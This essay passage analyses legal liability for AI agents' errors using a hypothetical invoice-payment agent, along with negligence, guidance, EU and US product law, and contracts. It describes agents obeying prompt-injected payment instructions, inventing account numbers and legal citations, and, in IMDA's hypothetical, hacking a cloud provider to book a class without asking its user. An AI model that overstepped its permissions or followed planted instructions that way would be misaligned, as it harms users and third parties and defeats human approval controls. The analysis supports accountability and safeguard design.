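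Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it would prevent. Hand reasoned, without using numbers, that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours because the harbour was crowded and the work hurried.

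In this part of the case, the careless party was the claimant, the barge's owner. It recovered all of its loss from the collision, because the workers would have ignored the attendant's advice about the lines anyway. But it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, which the attendant could have prevented. If a deployer sues its agent's supplier, its own missing precautions may likewise reduce what it recovers, but only for losses those precautions would have prevented.

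English courts weigh similar factors without a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, and the House of Lords held that the club wasn't negligent, because balls rarely travelled that far.

### What the formula requires for the invoices

The following figures are made up. The company receives 12,000 invoices a year, of which 300 change the vendor's bank details. Three of those 300 are fraudulent, and the agent obeys 20% of the frauds. At $48,000 each, the expected loss is

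3 × 0.2 × $48,000 = $28,800 a year

Calling a known number to confirm a change costs $6, so 300 calls cost $1,800. If the calls catch 90% of the frauds, they save $25,920 a year, so under the formula the deployer clearly must make them.

Calling about every invoice would cost $72,000, which is more than the whole expected loss. If the company already calls about changes, the other 11,700 calls would cost $70,200 and prevent at most $2,880 of expected loss.

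The answer for changed details depends on the figures. Each row below alters one of them.

| Assumption | Expected loss | Saved by the calls | Cost of the calls | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $28,800 | $25,920 | $1,800 | Yes |
| 3,000 changes a year, still three frauds | $28,800 | $25,920 | $18,000 | Yes |
| The agent obeys 1% of frauds | $1,440 | $1,296 | $1,800 | No |
| One fraud every ten years | $960 | $864 | $1,800 | No |
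| Invoices of $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,080 | $1,800 | No |

A company with invoices of many sizes could call only about the larger ones. With the original figures, 1% of changes are fraudulent, the agent obeys 20% of those, and a call catches 90%. A call saves 0.18% of the invoice's value on average, so it saves more than the $6 it costs when the invoice is above about $3,300.

The calls also help in version B if a comparison with the vendor record flags the invented account number as a change. But hallucination alone might not justify the calls. If the agent invented one account number a year, and one in a hundred such numbers belonged to somebody, the expected loss would be only $480 a year. That loss would still justify a few lines of code to check that the number appears in the invoice.

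In a real case, the parties would argue mostly about the probability. A company might point to its model's 0.41% attack success rate in a published test and say that calls were unnecessary. But that rate measures how often the model follows planted instructions, and a model that never follows them may still act on a thief's email announcing new bank details. The probability also depends on the precautions, since thieves who learn that a company never checks invoices below $3,300 will send smaller ones.

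The parties may also disagree about whose losses count. If the unpaid vendor sues over its $6,000 in penalties and loan charges, the company could argue that its own potential loss of $48,000 should not count. The expected loss would then be 0.6 × $6,000 = $3,600, and the calls would prevent $3,240 of it, which is still more than their $1,800 cost.

### Why common practice is not a full defence

The company might reply that no other business using the same agent makes these calls. Hand dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed a forecast that would have sent careful captains into shelter. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with receivers.

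Judge Hand still found the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Receivers were cheap, fairly reliable and the only means of getting the forecast at sea. The captains had their own radios aboard, but these were out of order. A deployer that installs a safeguard but doesn't keep it working is in much the same position.

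The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests, because Hand noted that the trade had no settled custom on radios for him to reject. Common practice is still strong evidence of reasonable care, and it may help a deployer that used an agent as most careful businesses did.

It probably wouldn't help the invoice company. The FBI has long advised businesses to confirm changed payment details by telephone, because thieves were deceiving accounts staff with false invoices well before agents existed. If the company stopped making these calls when it bought the agent, it abandoned an established precaution.

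### What official and industry guidance recommends

Guidance can show what precautions were available and thought worthwhile. The five-country guidance of May 2026 was issued in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work. A company whose agent can send $48,000 without approval has arguably ignored that advice.

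The guidance describes a similar company whose procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. The company reviewed those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time, because these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

Several recommendations bear directly on the invoice case:

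- Require human approval for high-impact actions, and have the designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are.
- Confirm critical parts of the agent's output against multiple sources.
- Start with limited access and extend it gradually.
- Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.
- State in company policy who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns the risk.

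Comparing an account number with the vendor record is a simple way to follow the recommendation about multiple sources. The guidance covers both prompt injection and hallucination, so a claimant could cite it in either version of the invoice case.

Singapore's IMDA launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, making named people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and giving users the information and training they need. It also warns that people may approve an agent's actions too readily.

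In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for agents. The first three are attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools and abuse of privileges. The list also includes poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. No entry deals only with hallucination, so the list would help a claimant more in version A than in version B.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework's 2024 supplement on generative AI covers invented facts, which NIST calls confabulation, and indirect prompt injection. NIST began adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents, in 2025, and launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

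#### What the guidance is worth in court

None of these documents binds a deployer. The five-country guidance includes a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice. US courts often let juries consider such documents as evidence of reasonable care, alongside expert testimony and common practice, but a jury can decide that a deployer who departed from the documents was still careful. Following them doesn't guarantee a defence either, for the reason Hand gave in *The T.J. Hooper*.

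The five-country guidance contains around a hundred recommended practices, and almost every deployer will have missed some. A claimant therefore has to point to an omission that contributed to the loss. If a single agent paid an invoice, it is irrelevant whether the company tested how its agents behave in groups. The relevant omission is the failure to confirm the account number, which is hard to justify because confirming it would have taken little effort.

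A few US states give recognised frameworks more weight by statute. Ohio offers a defence to certain data breach claims for businesses whose security programmes reasonably conform to a listed framework, such as NIST's. Texas has a defence based on NIST's AI framework, but it applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general, not to claims by victims. Neither statute would clearly protect the invoice company from a claim by its vendor.

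### Security duties under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The last three factors are close to Hand's three variables, but the GDPR makes them part of a binding duty. Breaking that duty can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

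Article 82 also gives victims a right to compensation. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that the theft alone didn't prove that the agency's security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate, a burden that defendants in ordinary negligence claims don't bear. It also couldn't escape liability just because criminals had caused the harm.

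The GDPR protects information about people, so it would matter a great deal if a prompt injection made an agent email customers' records to a thief, and less if the agent misdirected a payment. It covers a self-employed vendor's bank details but generally not a large company's.

The EU AI Act sets more specific duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model err. The provider is mainly responsible for meeting this requirement. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

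Neither article applied in December 2026. They were originally due to apply to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year moved this date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The articles will cover the recruiter in David C's example, whose system reads a CV with a hidden instruction, because systems that score job applicants are high-risk. An ordinary invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, although national courts may take a breach into account.

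### *Mata v. Avianca* and the duty to verify

The clearest rule so far on checking a model's output comes from court rulings on lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and ChatGPT invented several judicial decisions. Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without looking any of them up, having read it only for style and grammar.

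Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys" to ensure that their filings are accurate. The penalty was $5,000, according to Matthew Russell Lee's *$5000 Fine for Lawyers Using ChatGPT to Sue Avianca* (2023).

The case supports only limited conclusions because Castel found bad faith as well as carelessness. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions and failed to find it, and both lawyers stood by the citations after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early. The fine was meant to deter such conduct, not to compensate anyone for a loss.

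Courts and regulators have since gone much further. Their 2026 orders include:

- In June, an Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the province's law society. An expert called this the highest such figure in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
- In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports the penalty.
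- In September, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- In October, a New York lawyer whose false citations had already led the judge to end the case had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
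- In November, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

The New York order comes closest to addressing who bears a loss, because the money went to people who had spent time exposing the false citations. In each of these cases, the lawyers rather than the model's developer paid.

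The problem extends beyond North America. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*, 2026). In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 affected cases in judgments published in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*, 2026). One was a $21 million dispute between oil companies in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling. The barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 UK cases, including suspected ones, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

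### When nobody reads the output

Most of the lawyers and litigants in these cases had used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A person could have checked each document before filing it, whereas an invoice agent is meant to work without anyone reading each payment order.

*Mata* can be read to let a deployer leave output unread if something reliable checks the parts that matter. LoDuca read the document, and his failure was that he never looked up the cases it cited. Software can sometimes do that kind of checking better than a person can, and a program that searched a legal database for each citation would have found the problem at once. If *Mata* instead means that a person must read everything a model produces before it has any effect, then deploying most agents is careless, because they are designed to act without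 that review.

That interpretation also fits the Hand formula. Looking up a few cases costs little, while a false precedent can mislead a court and ruin a client's case. Having a person verify all 12,000 invoices by telephone would cost far more than it saved.

Lawyers may still face a stricter standard than other deployers. US federal rules require a lawyer to sign each filing, which certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. Handing the work to an agent doesn't remove that duty. According to LLRX, courts and disciplinary bodies will probably apply the rules on supervising human assistants to agents. They would ask whether the lawyer had evaluated the risk, limited the agent's authority, configured it responsibly, monitored it, and responded properly when something went wrong. Because those questions concern the whole system, a lawyer could meet the standard without reading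 every email the agent sends, but would still have to check court filings.

For an ordinary business, *Moffatt* is a closer precedent than *Mata*. An accounts department has no equivalent of the lawyer's signature on a court filing, and nobody at Air Canada read the chatbot's answer before the customer did. The tribunal required reasonable care but did not require an employee to read each answer, so automated checks could be enough.

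### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a more definite standard for agents, with four requirements:

1. **Confirmation.** Before an action that is irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or likely to affect third parties, the agent describes it and obtains the user's approval.
2. **Transparency.** When the agent makes a recommendation that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
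3. **Checks while running.** The agent periodically verifies that it is still pursuing the user's goal. This may involve an outside evaluator, a limit on tool calls or a renewal of permissions.
4. **Logs.** Whoever controls the recording system keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao addresses the standard mainly to developers, but a deployer that configures its own agent makes many of the same choices. In the invoice case, a compliant agent would stop before paying a new account, show the employee that the account number came from an email and not from the vendor record, and log the employee's answer.

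A user can switch off some confirmations by choosing an autonomous mode. Yao thinks an informed and specific choice to do so may increase the user's share of the blame. But it doesn't excuse a design in which permission to send replies counts as permission to publish false accusations.

The standard is attractive mainly because a court can apply it by checking whether the agent had certain features, without understanding machine learning. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) similarly propose using an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took care.

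But a feature can exist without working, like the captains' broken radios. A confirmation screen that doesn't show the account on record would meet the requirement but wouldn't help the employee much. The court would still have to ask how much of the loss the feature could have been expected to prevent. Yao acknowledges that the standard needs testing, since people may get used to confirmation requests or be overwhelmed by warnings about uncertainty.

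### Logs as evidence

Logs matter because they can show whether the case is version A or version B, whether an employee approved the payment, and whether somebody dismissed a warning from the software. A missing log can't have caused the $48,000 loss, because logs don't stop payments.

The party that keeps the log is often the one with the most to lose from it. Yao would therefore let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, presume that the missing records would have hurt the party that controlled them, or shift the burden of proof to that party.

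This goes beyond current US law. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule covers records that a party should have preserved for litigation, so it doesn't help much against a company that never recorded its agent's actions.

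English law offers claimants slightly more help. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a former crew member sued over hearing loss after the employer had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that courts should judge a claimant's evidence benevolently when the defendant's own breach has made the facts hard to prove. A claimant could extend that reasoning to an agent's missing logs, but would first need to show that the deployer had a duty to keep them.

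A log is only useful if it is reliable and someone can interpret it. The five-country guidance recommends preventing agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person to approve any deletion. It also describes a payment error in which several agents each made part of the decision, and the fragmented logs didn't show which one was at fault. Recording everything can also create legal problems, because prompts may be full of personal data that the GDPR doesn't allow a company to keep indefinitely.

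### The objection that constant confirmation defeats the purpose

A business buys an agent so that its staff don't have to approve every step. If the invoice agent saves $5 of staff time per invoice, it saves $60,000 a year. Calling about every invoice would cost $72,000, so the company would be better off without the agent. Frequent approval requests may also make people less careful, as seems to have happened with the programmers who reviewed a coding agent's commands.

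Yao's standard is open to this objection if it is read literally. Every payment is hard to reverse and affects a third party, so the agent would have to ask 12,000 times a year. Yao calls for gates proportionate to the risk but doesn't say how large a payment must be to count as financially material.

The Hand formula can supply that limit. With the made-up figures, a person needs to check only invoices with changed accounts, which are 2.5% of the total, and could skip those below about $3,300. For the other 97.5%, software would match each account number with the vendor record, and the agent would then pay without interruption. The employee would see about one request per working day, each with a specific reason for suspicion.

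This works because a payment to a known account is easy to recognise. An agent that negotiates contracts or answers customers has no such list, so its deployer may have to either confirm its actions often or give it narrower powers. If the agent that committed Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship had been required to ask before promising any money, it could still have contacted people all night.

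## Strict liability and contracts: when developers and suppliers pay

The company in the invoice case bought its agent from a supplier, which built it on a developer's model and connected it to other firms' tools. The company could sue one of these firms for negligence to recover its loss, but the rule on pure economic loss would hinder that claim here too. The two other routes, product liability and contract, don't require proof of carelessness.

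### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the articles, add that software counts whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A business that sells another firm's agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If the defect is in the underlying model, an injured person can claim from the model's developer as well as the agent's supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable.

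A deployer is also a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies an agent it bought and then puts it into service.

A chatbot that hallucinates a fact has arguably supplied only information, which is not a product. If an agent deletes files because of the same false fact, however, the damage comes from running the software, which is how the recitals describe harm from software. National courts will have to decide how to distinguish supplying false information from causing damage by running.

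A data feed can count as part of a product if the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. The European Parliament and Council give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A web page that an agent happens to read doesn't count. A tool that the user connects doesn't count either if the agent's manufacturer only made the connection technically possible, but the tool's own maker may be liable for it.

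The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially. A firm that builds such software into a paid agent is liable for defects in that software.

### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to learn, its effect in combination with other products, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, so a security weakness can make a product defective.

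A successful prompt injection doesn't by itself prove that an agent is defective, because no agent resists every attack and the public may not be entitled to expect one that does. A claimant would do better to argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent not to follow instructions on a web page to erase a disk.

Several arguments that might help a supplier in a negligence case are weak under the directive. Warning users that agents make mistakes doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but prompt injection and hallucination are both well known, and the defence doesn't apply merely because nobody can fully fix them.

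Other rules favour the supplier. Releasing a safer model doesn't prove that the previous one was defective. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless it came from software under the manufacturer's control or from a lack of necessary security updates. Suppliers of agents usually keep that control, since they can change the model or the software around it at any time.

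An update can bring an older agent under the directive. If a supplier sold an agent in November 2026 and substantially modifies it in 2027, the modified agent counts as newly placed on the market. Replacing the model might be a substantial modification if it changes the agent's performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee and increases the danger.

### Proof, and the attacker's part

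The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The supplier holds most of the evidence, so the directive helps the claimant in three ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
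- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. Suppose a family asks an agent to rename its photos and the agent deletes them. That looks like an obvious malfunction, and the family wouldn't have to find out whether the agent had hallucinated. If the supplier showed that a planted instruction had caused the deletion, it could argue that an attack isn't an ordinary circumstance. The family would then have to base its claim on the agent's weak security.

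But the supplier couldn't reduce the family's compensation by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for damage that a defect also caused, and the recitals mention someone who exploits a security vulnerability. Under US negligence law, by contrast, the attacker's crime can end the defendant's liability or reduce its share. Article 13 does allow a reduction for the injured person's own fault, for instance if the family had neglected to install a security update.

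### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Each loss in the table is assumed to result from a defect in an agent.

| Loss | Who suffers it | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| $48,000 sent to the wrong account | The invoice company | No |
| $6,000 in penalties and loan charges | The unpaid vendor | No |
| Savings sent to a stranger | A consumer | No |
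| A deleted customer database | A business | No |
| Leaked private messages | A consumer | No, though data protection law may help |
| Deleted family photos with no backup | A consumer | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Burst pipes after an agent turned off the heating | A homeowner | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | A consumer | Yes |

The company's claim fails because the company isn't a natural person and because its loss is purely financial. A self-employed vendor is a natural person, but their claim for the same kind of loss would still fail.

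The rules on property and data may seem inconsistent to someone who works from home. If an agent ruins a laptop that a photographer uses for both work and family, the directive covers the laptop, because it excludes only property used exclusively for work. It doesn't cover photos on the laptop that the photographer also uses professionally, because any professional use excludes data. Even when the directive covers the data, there may be no financial loss to compensate if a free backup exists.

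In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. Businesses could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that national law recognises, so it might have been more useful to the invoice company. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member, Arba Kokalari, said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act does not give victims a right to damages.

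### Whether an agent is a product in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida became the first court to rule on a generative AI system. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot, died by suicide. The court let most of her claims proceed. It treated the app as a product for her claims about design defects, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

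This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information, and it should help people harmed by an agent's actions. However, the ruling only allowed the case to continue. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Treating an agent as a product wouldn't let the invoice company recover its $48,000. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that when a defective product damages only the product itself, a commercial buyer must rely on its contract. That was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule against recovering purely financial loss through product liability.

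#### The need for a safer alternative

If an agent injures someone or damages property, the claimant will usually have to argue that the agent's design was defective, since every copy works the same way. Many states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In others, the test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California's courts allow either approach, and they require the manufacturer to justify its design once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

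A claimant could propose a more resistant model as the alternative design, but because no model is immune, the claimant would also have to show that this one would probably have resisted the attack. A defendant could object that a design like CaMeL prevents the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. The easiest alternative to defend is a narrow one, such as software that requires confirmation before the agent deletes anything permanently.

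US law also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects normally cause. A summary on the website for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project criticises the Restatement (Third) for defining a malfunction as a departure from the product's design. That definition works better for an exploding bottle than for a language model, because nobody designs a model's individual outputs. An invented account number may therefore not count as a malfunction, even though it isn't what the buyer expected.

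The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements, announced a project in 2024 to draft principles on civil liability for AI. The principles could influence courts but won't bind them. They will cover only bodily injury and property damage, so they won't settle who pays when an agent causes only financial loss.

#### A model bill from the Future of Life Institute

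In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, offered state legislatures a bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, that would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The proposal's definition of a frontier model might not cover a small model that only reads invoices.

When deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against prompt injection and whether people could realistically use its controls. An approval button that nobody has time to use wouldn't protect the developer. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. Like California's AB 316, the bill would rule out the defence that the model acted autonomously.

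Ordinary fine-tuning or writing a new prompt wouldn't shift responsibility away from the model's developer. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would each owe the victim the full amount and could then recover shares from one another. A deployer might therefore have to pay the victim first and then seek a share from a much larger developer.

The bill doesn't list the types of loss that count, and it leaves the rest of state product liability law in place. Courts would probably still refuse to compensate the invoice company for purely financial loss.

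### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, who also co-leads the American Law Institute's project, argues that negligence should remain the main basis for developers' liability. Product liability normally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it may not cover a developer that runs a dangerous model internally, lets thieves copy it or gives it away. Negligence can cover all three. It also lets a court weigh a model's benefits to people other than its buyers. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful functions, because they would pay for all the harm but couldn't charge for all the benefit.

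Ramakrishnan acknowledges two weaknesses in current negligence law, one of which is the rule on financial loss. If a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer, the developer generally isn't liable in negligence for the consumer's financial loss.

To close this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person committed them. Version A of the invoice case wouldn't fall under this duty, because a clerk fooled by a thief commits no crime. Version B is arguable, because a clerk who knowingly made up an account number and passed it off as the vendor's would be deceiving the employer, but a model that hallucinates may have no comparable knowledge.

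Ramakrishnan also suggests a duty based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. This duty fits version B better, since people expect a payment agent not to invent account numbers. In version A, the developer could argue that years of public warnings had lowered expectations.

The other weakness is that carelessness inside an AI company is expensive to prove. Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction rule to negligence law. A claimant who showed that a model's behavior was clearly flawed could reach a jury without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care.

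Even the stronger version leaves the victim with residual loss, which is loss that occurs although every party took reasonable precautions. A developer that proves it took care avoids liability, whether the agent hallucinated or obeyed a planted instruction. Some careful developers would probably be held liable anyway, because a jury that has seen a striking malfunction may not believe them.

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, and so also wants regulation before release. This problem could be worse under negligence than under strict liability, because a developer's own test results can show that it knew of a risk and did too little about it.

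### Putting the loss on the cheapest avoider

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid them most cheaply. That party then decides which precautions are worth their price and pays for the accidents that still happen. Unlike negligence, this rule assigns the remaining losses to a party chosen in advance.

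With the earlier made-up figures, the invoice company still expects to lose $2,880 a year to thieves even when it calls vendors about changed bank details. If no further precaution is worth its cost, that $2,880 is residual loss.

A single company wouldn't spend much to remove a loss of $2,880 a year. But an agent's supplier that had to cover the residual losses of 1,000 such customers would pay $2.88 million a year. Spending $500,000 a year on an improvement that halved those losses would save it $1.44 million. This is the best economic argument for making suppliers pay for residual loss from injection, because one improvement to the product protects every customer.

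If the supplier had to pay for everything in the same example, the company could save $1,800 by no longer making calls. The expected loss would then return to $28,800, and the supplier would bear all of it. A rule that reduces the company's compensation when it has been careless would prevent this. The EU directive has such a rule for the injured people it covers.

Different parties can therefore be the cheapest avoider of different errors. The Future of Life Institute argues in its bill that developers are best placed to prevent harm because only they control the training data, design choices and test results. This argument is persuasive for errors caused by a model's tendency to obey planted text or to guess, but much less so for errors in a vendor's bank account details, which the company already has on file and can check with a few lines of code. A consumer with a personal assistant agent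 usually has neither vendor records nor access to the code, so the agent's supplier is probably the cheapest avoider in that case.

One objection is that finding the party that could have prevented each accident at the lowest cost could require as much evidence as proving negligence. Legislatures could reduce the evidence needed by deciding in advance who bears whole categories of loss, such as losses from consumer agents, but they would sometimes choose the wrong party.

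### IMDA's midnight booking

IMDA's working group tested negligence and strict liability on the same hypothetical case. Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant agent, which can operate a web browser. She tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

The agent needs Alice's personal details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into Z's servers. The attack prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers have their identities stolen.

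Z and its customers would struggle to win a negligence claim. The group agreed that harm was foreseeable, but Y had no close relationship with Z's customers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. Each firm could also argue that it took care. The model's developer might have trained it to refuse illegal acts, Y might have tested it, and the browser tool worked correctly. Alice gave sensible instructions, and watching the agent constantly would have defeated its purpose. A court might also find the losses too remote, because hacking a cloud provider is an extreme step for an agent asked to book a class.

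Under strict liability, the victims could claim from any member of a defined group, such as the developer, Y and the deployer. The members would then divide the cost among themselves. The law could make one of them pay first so that the victims don't have to wait long.

Supporters of strict liability in the working group valued the quick compensation and the incentive to build safer products. Opponents feared unlimited liability and objected that careful firms would pay as much as careless ones. Others replied that even careful firms had chosen to release something they knew to be unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping liability, applying the rule only to high-risk or consumer uses, and limiting how many steps away from the agent a victim could be. Z would be one step away and the identity theft victims perhaps two.

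A majority of the participants thought existing common law could deal with many cases. The participants included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI, who took part as individuals, though their companies would pay more under strict liability. The group left open who should bear the loss when everyone has taken care. It suggested considering what each party disclosed, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and who benefits from its use.

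The agent's input was not corrupted in this case. If a prompt injection planted on the booking page had caused the agent to break into Z's servers, a negligence claim against Y and the developer would still fail as long as both had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, Y or the developer would pay.

Strict liability would help these victims only if it covered their kind of loss. Under the EU directive, Z couldn't claim because it is a company, and its customers couldn't claim for leaked data or for purely financial loss.

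### What contracts can move

The invoice company's best chance of recovering its $48,000 is therefore a contract claim, but the supplier usually writes the terms. In IMDA's hypothetical, Y's terms state that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a finding that frontier developers routinely disclaim liability in business contracts and pass it to firms less able to test the model.

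Banks can also try to assign losses in advance. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

Suppose the invoice company pays its supplier $12,000 a year under a contract with four common kinds of terms. The effects below are typical, but the exact wording and the governing law could change them.

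| Term | Effect in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer: the supplier doesn't promise accurate output | The company may have no breach of contract to complain about |
| Cap: the supplier's total liability is one year's fees | The company recovers at most $12,000 and bears the other $36,000 |
| Supervision: the company must review every payment | The supplier can blame the company for not doing so |
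| Indemnity: the company reimburses the supplier for outsiders' claims | If the vendor won $6,000 from the supplier, the company would repay it |

A supervision clause can conflict with the reason for buying the product. If the supplier advertised an agent that pays bills without human help, the company could argue that a duty to review all 12,000 invoices is unreasonable.

Some laws limit contract terms that exclude or cap liability. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Acts in England and Singapore, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other harm caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. Courts are more willing to uphold a cap between two large companies than one imposed on a consumer. US courts generally enforce caps between businesses, with exceptions that vary by state, such as for fraud or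 gross negligence.

#### Why an outsider isn't bound

Y's terms may limit what Alice can claim from Y because she accepted them, but a contract can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it, such as Z and its customers. According to IMDA, a disclaimer may still affect whether Y owed anyone a duty of care, but that argument is weaker against people who never saw the disclaimer. If Y promised Alice that it would pay for any damage, the doctrine of privity would normally prevent Z from enforcing that promise, unless the contract or a statute gave Z the right.

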